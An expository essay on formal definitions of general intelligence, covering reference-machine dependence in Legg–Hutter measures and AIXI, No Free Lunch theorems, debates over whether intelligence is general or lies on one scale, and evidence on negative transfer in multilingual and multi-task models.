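The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter. Any universal machine can run a program written for another if it also has an interpreter, a piece of code that translates between them. If the interpreter is 500 bits long, any program for the first machine has an equivalent on the second that is at most 500 bits longer. Another interpreter translates in the opposite direction, so the values of K on the two machines differ by at most a constant, *c*, which depends on the machines but not on the environment.

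An extra 500 bits hardly matters to a program of a billion bits, but universal intelligence gives most of its weight to environments with short programs. Because K is an exponent, each bit added to it halves an environment's weight. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that, once the weights are scaled to sum to 1, changing the machine can multiply an environment's weight by at most 4^c. In the example, a constant of 3, which allows a factor of up to 64, is enough to reverse the ranking, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that two agents stay in the same order when the machine changes. With a constant of 10, the limit is about a million.

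Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how extreme the effect of choosing a machine can be. For any environment, he builds a machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes that environment. Every ordinary program still runs, but only after a row of zeros. With eleven zeros, the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 1/1,000. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue ranks as one of the most intelligent agents possible.

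### What Leike and Hutter proved

Hutter later helped show that AIXI has the same problem. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study "universal priors", sets of weights that give every computable environment some chance of being the real one. Different reference machines produce different priors. A universal prior remains universal even if someone moves most of its weight onto one invented environment, and Leike and Hutter use this to construct some very bad priors.

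Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" starts from any policy, or complete rule for choosing actions, that a computer can follow. The invented environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. After the agent's first departure, it gives no reward for the rest of time, which they call going to hell. An agent that follows the policy sees what it would see in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence that it isn't in the invented one. AIXI with this prior will keep to the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls almost to zero. For example, if the policy predicts only every third binary digit correctly, AIXI will get only a third of the digits right, while tossing a coin would get about half right.

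Their "indifference prior" applies to an agent with a finite lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions so that, averaged over all programs, they have no effect on what happens in its lifetime. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

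Leike and Hutter draw these conclusions about universal intelligence:

- Whatever machine the measure uses, there is another machine that gives an AIXI with a score as close as one likes to the lowest possible.
- Whatever machine AIXI uses, there is a version of the measure on which it scores as close as one likes to 0, while some other agent scores close to 1.
- For any policy that a computer can follow, there is a version of the measure on which it scores as close as one likes to the maximum. One such policy is to do nothing.

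They also prove that every policy is "Pareto optimal" over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but since every policy has it, the result doesn't set AIXI apart.

Together with Hibbard's construction, this means that changing the machine can reverse any ranking of two agents. If A beats B in some environment, B must beat A in another, because otherwise A would do at least as well everywhere. A machine that gives that other environment nearly all the effective weight will rank B higher.

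### What remains of the measure

These machines are contrived, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. On the indifference machine, for example, every program is longer than the number of steps in the agent's lifetime. The results show that bad machines exist, but not that a sensible researcher would choose one. Legg and Hutter had already admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, and reported that the ranking of their own simple examples was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. Their expectation is plausible but unproven, and researchers could test it by writing the same environments in several ordinary programming languages.

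"Natural" is hard to define. One proposal is to allow only machines that need a short interpreter to run programs for an agreed standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. The dogmatic machine might also pass. If AIXI is to conform whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Markus Müller tried to derive a natural machine from the lengths of the interpreters between machines, but the stable set of probabilities he was looking for does not exist.

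Part of the theory holds whichever machine is chosen. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence that a program could generate, changing the machine changes the limit on its number of errors only by a constant. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not of those it never tries. Making it explore more can help. Leike and Hutter cite an agent called BayesExp whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine, but to do so it must take actions that it calculates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

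Exploration improves the agent but does not determine which reference machine the measure should use. The machine is the kind of free parameter that Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid, although the formula still gives every agent exactly one score once a machine is chosen. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists in this area usually treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every machine. This works well for theorems about prediction but not for ranking agents, because no agent scores higher than another on every machine. The survey *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that many people consider dependence on the machine a main challenge even for prediction.

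*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests, as a practical solution for prediction, that everyone agree on one minimal machine. If researchers did this for universal intelligence, informed people could in principle agree on which of two agents scores higher, just as they agree on which of two tables is longer. But agreeing on a machine would not give anyone a reason to want a high score on it.

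Occam's razor is supposed to justify giving simpler environments more weight, but not everyone accepts this. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging an agent over many environments. But they object that "simplicity" is vague, and that they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. The second objection is stronger than the first, which is weak here because K is exact once someone has chosen a machine. Hibbard adds that short programs make good answers, but that this measure uses programs as questions, and longer ones arguably deserve more weight because they are harder. His suggestion can be followed only so far, since with infinitely many environments the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

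### Goertzel's weights for goals and environments

Goertzel's alternative makes the choice of weights an explicit part of the definition. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, observes that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with specialisation in particular environments and goals. He defines an agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" as

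Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), summed over environments, goals and periods of time

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal *g* in that environment. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over a period of length *T*, and 0 if it doesn't. V is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal over that period.

A hospital, for example, could give most of the weight to wards and clinics. Within a ward, it could give reading a scan far more weight than winning at chess. It could judge the scan reading over minutes and a course of treatment over months. Legg and Hutter's measure is roughly the special case in which program length determines the weights.

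Goertzel also proposes an "efficient" version that divides each success by the computing power used to achieve it. Legg and Hutter had rejected this idea, pointing out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Which version to use depends on the purpose. A buyer with a fixed budget will want the efficient one, but someone who needs a cure for a disease may not care how much computing it takes.

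A separate formula measures breadth. It calculates what share of an agent's total success comes from each combination of environment, goal and period, then takes the entropy of those shares, which is higher when the shares are more even. On ten tasks with equal weights and equal computing costs, a system with the same score on every task has a breadth of about 3.3 bits, whether that score is 60 or 1. A system that scores 100 on six tasks and 0 on four also averages 60, but its breadth is about 2.6 bits.

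Goertzel's formulas leave the weights open, so any disagreement about them is explicit, whereas in Legg and Hutter's measure it is implicit in the choice of a machine. But a company could also choose weights that suit its own product. Goertzel does have views about the weights. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), he looks for a definition that avoids both "excessive mathematical generality" and excessive anthropomorphism, and bases one on the situation of agents that have bodies and interact socially. Hibbard prefers to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables and limits on program length, which makes them more like the physical world.

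### Comparing systems without any weights

Weights don't affect which of two systems counts as more general if one does at least as well as the other on every problem and better on some. This could easily happen on the hospital's list, but it never happens over all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there.

That set includes an environment that gives the maximum reward to any agent whose first answer to a sum is wrong, and nothing to an agent that gets it right. Hardly anyone would count failure there against a system. But leaving that environment out, or giving it a tiny weight, means deciding which problems matter. "Maximally general" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a list of problems, a reference machine or a set of weights. A laboratory that published its choice would have a much more exact goal, but other people could reasonably ask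 why it had chosen those problems.

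## Whether anything, humans included, is good at every problem

If every possible problem counts equally, which looks like the most neutral choice of weights, no system is better than any other. This is the conclusion of the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute published in the 1990s, some of them with William Macready. Critics of AGI often cite them as proof that a general system is impossible, or that it must lose to specialised ones.

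### The theorem and a three-point example

Wolpert and Macready's 1997 version is about search, such as looking for the lowest point in a landscape by measuring the height at one spot after another. A search algorithm is any rule that picks the next spot from the heights measured so far. Its performance can be any score calculated from the heights it finds, counting only new spots. All search algorithms get the same average score when every possible landscape is given equal weight. Wolpert points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that, on this average, an algorithm that walks downhill to find low ground does no better than one that walks uphill. The average covers every way of assigning heights to spots, and in nearly all of those the height at one spot is no guide to the height one step away. The result seems absurd because real landscapes are mostly smooth.

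In Wolpert's version for learning, a learner sees the correct labels for some points and has to predict the rest. Suppose there are three points, each labelled 0 or 1, and the learner sees the first two labels and predicts the third. There are eight possible labellings: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Whichever two labels the learner sees, the third is 0 in one labelling and 1 in another, so any prediction is right in exactly one of them. There are four possible pairs of first labels, so every prediction rule is right for four of the eight labellings.

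Now suppose the label changes at most once along the row. This excludes 010 and 101, so the rules are no longer equal.

| Labellings | "Repeat the last label" is right | "Switch" is right |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 4 times | 4 times |
| The 6 with at most one change | 4 times | 2 times |
| The 2 with two changes (010 and 101) | 0 times | 2 times |

If all labellings have equal weight, seeing more labels doesn't help predict the next one. After a million zeros in a row, the next label is still as likely to be 1 as 0. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) cites a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that the uniform average describes a completely random universe in which learning is impossible. All learners therefore do equally well there.

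Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert never justified the equal weights, and they prefer a weaker claim that needs no average. Any learning algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In the example, "repeat" does badly on the labelling 010 and "switch" does well. Every such learner therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, and it fails where that preference is wrong.

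This weaker claim is harder to avoid than the original. It holds even for a system that contains many algorithms and picks one to suit the problem, because the rule for picking is itself an algorithm. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests that the theorem would not apply to such a system. Wolpert shows that it does, using two imaginary scientists. One tests her favourite algorithms on part of the data and uses whichever did best, which is standard practice, while the other uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. In the three-point example, a system could repeat the last label if the first two match and predict the other label if they differ. It would be right on 000, 111, 010 and 101, which is again 4 out of 8.

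### The reply that the world has structure

People don't face a random sample of all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) made this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They measured complexity as Legg and Hutter did for environments, by the length of the shortest program that produces something. Nearly all long strings of random digits have no program much shorter than themselves. For instance, at most one binary string in 512 has a program 10 or more bits shorter than the string. If real data came from a uniform distribution, almost none of it would compress.

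Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the labels in real datasets are random. They trained a neural network to predict the labels, then used its predictions to encode them. The more probability the network gave to the correct label, the fewer bits that label took to record. They added the size of the compressed network itself, so that memorising the labels would not be enough to produce a low total. For most of the tabular datasets they tried, and for two standard image datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, so those labels were very unlikely to be random.

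Structure in the data helps only if learners have a bias that suits it, so Goldblum and colleagues also examined the learners. They took tables of data on subjects such as ad clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Engineers designed such networks for photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated. The network still predicted well, which they attribute almost entirely to a general preference for simple solutions.

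They found a similar preference in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They gave it sequences of numbers generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula n × (n + 2) with n starting at zero. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had not yet learned anything, produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than coin tosses would.

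These experiments are good evidence that one kind of learner can do well on problems that look unrelated, but they don't show that it matches the best specialist on each one. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind current language models, fail at some problems with short solutions. A transformer does a limited amount of computing on each input, and some simple, repetitive procedures need more.

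Wolpert's reply to such arguments is that showing real problems are non-uniform doesn't establish which algorithm suits them. In the three-point example, someone who learned only that the eight labellings were not equally likely would have no reason to prefer "repeat" to "switch". Goldblum and colleagues meet this objection better than most, because they measured a preference for simplicity in both the data and the networks. But they measured it in existing datasets, and applying the result to future problems assumes that the future will resemble the past. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption without relying on it. Wolpert's theorems are a version of Hume's point applied to algorithms, and the experiments don't refute it.

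But for someone deciding what to build, the experiments matter more. Someone who refuses to assume that the future will resemble the past has no more reason to trust a specialised system than a general one. Wolpert himself, in a 1996 paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, stressed that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice.

### What follows for AGI

Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, uses the theorem to reject one meaning of AGI, a system that can solve every possible problem within a fixed time. He is right that no such system can exist, but none of the four main definitions of AGI requires one. He criticises more modest definitions on other grounds.

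*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* sets out and replies to an argument by Kevin Kelly, a writer for *Wired*, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kelly thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialised one. Hoel supports this with the No Free Lunch theorem, and pictures mental abilities as sliders connected so that raising one usually lowers others.

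The theorem doesn't show this. It implies that a system that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, but the others need not be problems that anyone has. "Repeat" beats "switch" on the six smoother labellings and does worse on 010 and 101, which doesn't matter if those two never come up. Similarly, a system could be excellent at chess, contracts and medical notes and do worse than chance only on sequences with no pattern that anyone would want to predict. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that human brains have many abilities that could be given up, because evolution also shaped them for tasks that an artificial system might not need, such as managing their position in a social group.

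Chess and contracts might still compete for a system's memory or training time, but only measuring particular machines can show whether they do, and by how much. The theorem also holds for learners with unlimited memory, so it can't be the source of such a conflict.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to design models. That goes slightly too far, because the theorems are a good reason to ask what any "general" learner assumes about its problems. But they give no reason to expect that the assumption must be narrow.

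### LeCun and Hassabis on human intelligence

If no learner can be good at everything, then people can't be either. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about this in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because playing well requires exploring a tree of possible moves too large for human memory to hold.

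In 2019, LeCun gave a more striking example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them in infancy and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring parts of the scene. A learner without that assumption would do equally well with scrambled or original fibres, though it might need far more examples in both cases. Nobody has done the experiment, but it illustrates an inductive bias in the brain.

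Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines in this sense. On the chess example, he said that Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, but it is remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering can play so well, and that people invented chess (and the 747) at all.

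But nobody has unlimited time and memory. Suppose a task is to give the correct yes or no for every possible combination of answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. If the correct responses follow no pattern, writing them all down takes about 1.1 trillion bits, one for each combination. With 100 questions it takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store. Yampolskiy proposes a similar limit for people: if a person would need more than 120 years to learn a task that a fast computer learns in seconds, then for practical purposes humans can't learn it. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer isn't equivalent to a Turing machine even when it writes out its reasoning step by step, because it can only take in a finite amount of text.

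Unlimited resources would not be enough to make a learner universal either. For any computer program that predicts the next digit of a binary sequence, another program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report such results by Gordon Belot, who showed that no computable predictor is best by any of several standards of success. Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction avoids this problem only because no computer can run it. So a machine that can run any program cannot necessarily discover the right one from data.

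Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than his point about chess, because a home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if given enough memory, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. People differ from such a computer in that they can learn, within a lifetime, many things that evolution never prepared them for, and LeCun doesn't deny this.

Much of the dispute between Hassabis and LeCun is about the word "general". Both accept that brains are finite, that they suit some problems better than others and that machines play better chess. Hassabis calls such a brain general because its range is very wide, while LeCun refuses because its range is a tiny part of what is possible. In a talk that Columbia Engineering reported, LeCun said that he hates the term AGI and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. In 2020 he was happy to speak of "human-level intelligence",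 which many people mean by AGI. Later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, which is close to what Hassabis admires in the people who invented chess.

They do disagree about facts when it comes to language models. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. LeCun went further and said that the large language models underlying them would never reach it. That is a prediction about one way of building AI, and whether it is right doesn't depend on which of them uses the word "general" correctly.

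### Whether intelligence fits on one scale

Both sides of that argument could accept that generality comes in degrees. A stronger claim is that every mind has a place on a single scale, with chess programs low down, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject this claim in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, although, like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as an ability to achieve goals in environments.

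Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a tester who wants a single score must make arbitrary choices about which tasks to use, how to weight them and how to combine the results. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives it a very different score.

Even when testers agree on the tasks and weights, the way they combine scores can change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system scores 100, 100 and 10 on three equally important tasks, and another scores 60 on all three. The ordinary average puts the first system ahead by 70 to 60. A tester who thinks a serious weakness should count for more might instead multiply the three scores and take the cube root, which puts the second system ahead by 60 to about 46.

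Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that using human abilities as the standard is still arbitrary. They ask why apes shouldn't be the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People would also fail at nearly all their plans in the deep sea or in interstellar space, just as a language model fails in a desert without a power supply.

These choices matter little when one system is better than another at almost everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. Many rough comparisons of general intelligence therefore hold, even though there may be no exact scale for it.

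They build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems, which are broader than a chess program and better than people at one or more things, but below the ordinary human level at others. Her examples include Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and other chatbots that far exceeded people in some ways but struggled with basic tasks such as counting. GPT-5's scores on the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues chose were similarly uneven.

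Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a system that nobody could tell apart from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A savant system would have to become worse at some things to qualify. She warns that people who expect machines to become humanlike before superintelligent may be surprised, because a system could remain a savant until its last serious weakness disappeared.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of mind a "strange intelligence", and they caution against judging its general ability from a single type of result. Researchers can make an image classifier mistake one object for something completely different by changing a picture too slightly for people to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree with critics who take such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people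 lack general intelligence. They also argue that an excellent result on one kind of test doesn't establish that a system is capable in general.

### The correlation between human abilities

The best evidence for a single scale comes from psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to extract what scores on many tests have in common, which they call *g*, for general intelligence. If *g* is real, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument may be mistaken, at least about humans.

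Togelius objects that *g* depends on which tests psychologists have invented, and that different tests would yield a different measure. How much this matters depends on how strongly the tests correlate. Suppose two psychologists each choose *n* tests, with none in common, and the correlation between every pair of tests is *r*, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the tests have equal spreads of scores, the correlation between the two psychologists' totals is

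nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two sets of five tests are compared and the correlation between individual tests is 0.5, the sets' total scores correlate at about 0.83, so they rank people similarly. If the correlation between tests is only 0.1, the totals correlate at about 0.36, and the choice of tests matters a great deal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's rival models therefore largely agree when the correlations are strong. They acknowledge that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who believes that human abilities are much more separate than *g* suggests.

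The correlation also counts against Hoel's sliders. If improving one ability usually made others worse, people with good memories would tend to be bad at reasoning, and test scores would correlate negatively. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes this point, and adds that some human savants have an extraordinary skill without any notable weakness elsewhere. But this evidence is about differences between people, and doesn't show that one brain could keep improving at everything without limit.

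For humans, then, general intelligence explains some of what Shannon Vallor says it can't. *g* gives a reason to expect that someone who is good at verbal puzzles will also be good at visual ones, which a list of separate abilities doesn't. But *g* summarizes how people differ from one another, and many separate causes could produce it. François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that psychologists have no reason to include tasks that every human fails in their tests, so *g* can't show how general humans are compared with other possible minds.

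The correlation among human abilities also doesn't necessarily carry over to machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2024 study in which language models scored above the human average on IQ tests. A person with that score would probably be good at many other things, because these abilities go together in people. The same score is much weaker evidence about a language model, which could be good at verbal puzzles for reasons that have little to do with planning a delivery route. To find out whether AI systems have something like *g*, researchers would have to test many of them on many tasks and calculate the correlations. The answer would depend on which systems they included. Among language models built in similar ways, the larger ones might well do better at nearly everything, but adding chess programs and protein predictors to the sample would probably weaken the pattern.

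## How breadth can cost performance on a single task

Limited resources might force a single system to trade performance on chess against performance on contracts, although the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't. Most current models use one set of weights for all their tasks, and a developer's budget limits both the number of weights and the amount of training. A change that improves performance on one task can therefore reduce it on another. Researchers call the effect negative transfer when training on other tasks worsens performance on a task, and positive transfer when it improves performance.

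### Two tasks and two weights

During training, an algorithm measures the model's error on each task with a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights. The first task's gradient is (1, 0) and the second's is (−2, 1), so raising the first weight makes the first task worse and the second task better. The gradients add up to (−1, 1). A step of size *h* against this sum raises the first weight by *h* and lowers the second by *h*, which changes the losses by about

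Task 1: 1 × h + 0 × (−h) = h

Task 2: −2 × h + 1 × (−h) = −3h

The step counts as progress under the combined objective because the combined loss falls by 2h, even though the first task's loss rises. If the second gradient were (2, 1), the same procedure would produce positive transfer, lowering the first task's loss by 3h, with 2h of that coming from the second task's data.

Both tasks can sometimes improve despite a conflict like this. If the developer multiplies the first task's gradient by 2.25 before adding, the sum becomes (0.25, 1), and a step against it lowers the first loss by h/4 and the second by h/2. Any multiplier between 2 and 2.5 improves both tasks. But if the gradients were (1, 0) and (−1, 0), no multiplier would improve both.

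*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists two causes of negative transfer besides conflicting gradients. The tasks may need different internal representations, so the shared weights suit neither. Or one task may have so much more data that it dominates the updates. The paper argues that methods for rebalancing gradients treat the symptoms and leave open whether the tasks are compatible.

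### A hundred languages in one model

The best-known measurements come from models that learn many languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained models of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, performance fell in every language, and average accuracy with 100 languages was 67.7%, compared with 71.8% with 7. The researchers called this the "curse of multilinguality".

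Conneau and colleagues reduced the problem by making the network wider, which let a model trained on 30 languages match the one trained on 7. An even wider model trained on 100 languages still lagged, and they attributed this to having only 150,000 word pieces to cover every language. Their final model, with 550 million weights and 100 languages, scored 91.8 on a set of English tests, compared with 92.8 for a strong English-only model.

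They also found that one model for seven languages could outperform seven single-language models on the sentence test. The shared model averaged 80.0% after fine-tuning on the training examples in every language, while the single-language models averaged 77.5%. The gain was half a point in English and 6.4 points in Urdu. The comparison isn't quite even, since the shared model had a larger vocabulary, and without the extra training examples it scored only 76.2%.

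Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied the same trade-off with 774 training runs, on models of 10 million to 8 billion weights. They fitted a formula for the loss on one language:

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of text in the language being tested. L∞ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The exponent 0.11 means that a shortage of weights does more harm as languages are added. Because the other exponent is −0.04, the model also needs slightly less text in each language, since it learns something useful from the others.

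According to the formula, a developer who wants a model to cover four times as many languages, without doing worse in any of them, needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the text. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights multiplied by text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8. Training four separate models of the original size, each for a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original compute. The broad model therefore takes slightly less compute to train than the four narrower ones, but about 40% more to produce each answer.

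Longpre and colleagues also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hinders each of the others. A score of zero means that a model trained equally on two languages needs twice as much text as a single-language model to reach the same loss, and a negative score means it needs more. Pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so even languages with the same script interfered somewhat on average. English was one of the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison.

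Across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much help it got in return. The example with two weights can't explain this, because a small step on either task changes the other's loss by the same amount. The imbalance must build up over many steps.

### Adding weights without using them all

Extra weights usually increase the computation needed for every answer. Expert routing avoids most of that increase by splitting parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a router scores the experts and sends the token only to a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a language model with 1.6 trillion weights that uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token, although the developer still has to store all 1.6 trillion.

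Routing can remove the conflict in the earlier example. If the two tasks go to different experts, each can have its own copy of the weight on which their gradients conflict. The gradients become (1, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 1), and a step against their sum lowers the first loss by h and the second by 5h. This requires a third weight and a router that learns to tell the tasks apart.

An expert in this sense needn't do a job a person would recognise. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule chooses experts based only on which token it is given, so the same word goes to the same experts in a poem and in a proof. Other experts process every token.

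Because capacity matters so much, a conflict between tasks found in a small model may not exist in a large one. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (2026) describes earlier experiments on vision networks, where the size of the network and the amount of data affected which tasks helped each other. In those experiments, how well learning one task prepared a network to learn another did not predict whether the two tasks would help each other when trained together.

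### Recent results on maths, coding and classification

Negative transfer can still be severe. *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained simultaneously to detect mental health problems, emotions and positive or negative sentiment in text. The model found 92% of the anxiety cases but had an F1 score of zero for depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal posts (F1 combines how many cases a model finds with how often its detections are right). The paper attributes this to the simpler tasks overwhelming the harder one. But the model also never recognised positive sentiment, so it seems to have overused one answer in the mental health task and one in the sentiment task. Unbalanced data could cause that without any deep conflict between the tasks.

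*ProBel* (2026) found the opposite across five propaganda-detection tasks, which included deciding whether a text contains propaganda, naming the technique and marking the exact words. A model trained on all five matched or beat single-task models in most settings, with small losses at marking the words. Training only on English made a model worse on Arabic than it had been with no extra training.

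*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) made a more systematic comparison, using a language model with 4 billion weights. After some shared fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning in five areas, rewarding the model when an automatic check confirmed its answer. They trained one specialist in each area and another model on all five together, and also merged the five specialists into one model.

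| Test | Specialist in that area | One model trained on all five | Five specialists joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Science (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
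| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Using software tools (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

The jointly trained model beat the specialist on six of the nine tests but scored about two points lower on each coding test. It also used less computing, about 10,050 hours of processor time against 15,780 for the five specialists together. When the researchers cut each specialist's training to a fifth of the joint model's steps, so that both approaches used similar amounts of computing, the joint model scored 4.15 points higher on average.

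But joint training made the model worse at judging its own solutions. When the researchers asked each model to do this by reading through the reasoning, the average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning and 58.1 after joint training, while the joined specialists still scored 81 or above. That loss could outweigh a few points in maths for someone who needs a system to catch its own mistakes.

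### Armstrong's three abilities

Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* uses an invented model to show how specialists could outperform more general systems. In the model, an intelligence has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the product of the three scores, so a serious weakness in any one greatly reduces it. Armstrong assumes that the first three systems below take equal effort to build.

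| System | Abilities | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 |
| Specialist | (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 |
| Two specialists, joined badly | (21, 21, 5) | 2,205 |
| Two specialists, joined perfectly | (100, 100, 5) | 50,000 |

The specialist wins because Armstrong assumes that the same effort produces either a specialist whose abilities add up to 110 or a generalist whose abilities add up to 30. If equal effort produced equal totals, the generalist would win, since three numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Armstrong suggests reasons why extra breadth might take so much effort, for example that improving the spatial ability of a social intelligence might upset a delicate balance.

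Even with that assumption, the result depends on how well specialists combine. Armstrong supposes that joining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) in one brain gives only (21, 21, 5), which is weaker than either specialist alone. Perfect joining would give a power of 50,000, twenty times a specialist's, for twice the effort. The joined system overtakes a single specialist once it keeps about 22.4 points of each strong ability, a rather low threshold just above Armstrong's figure of 21. It needs about 32 points if it has to double the specialist's power to justify the doubled effort.

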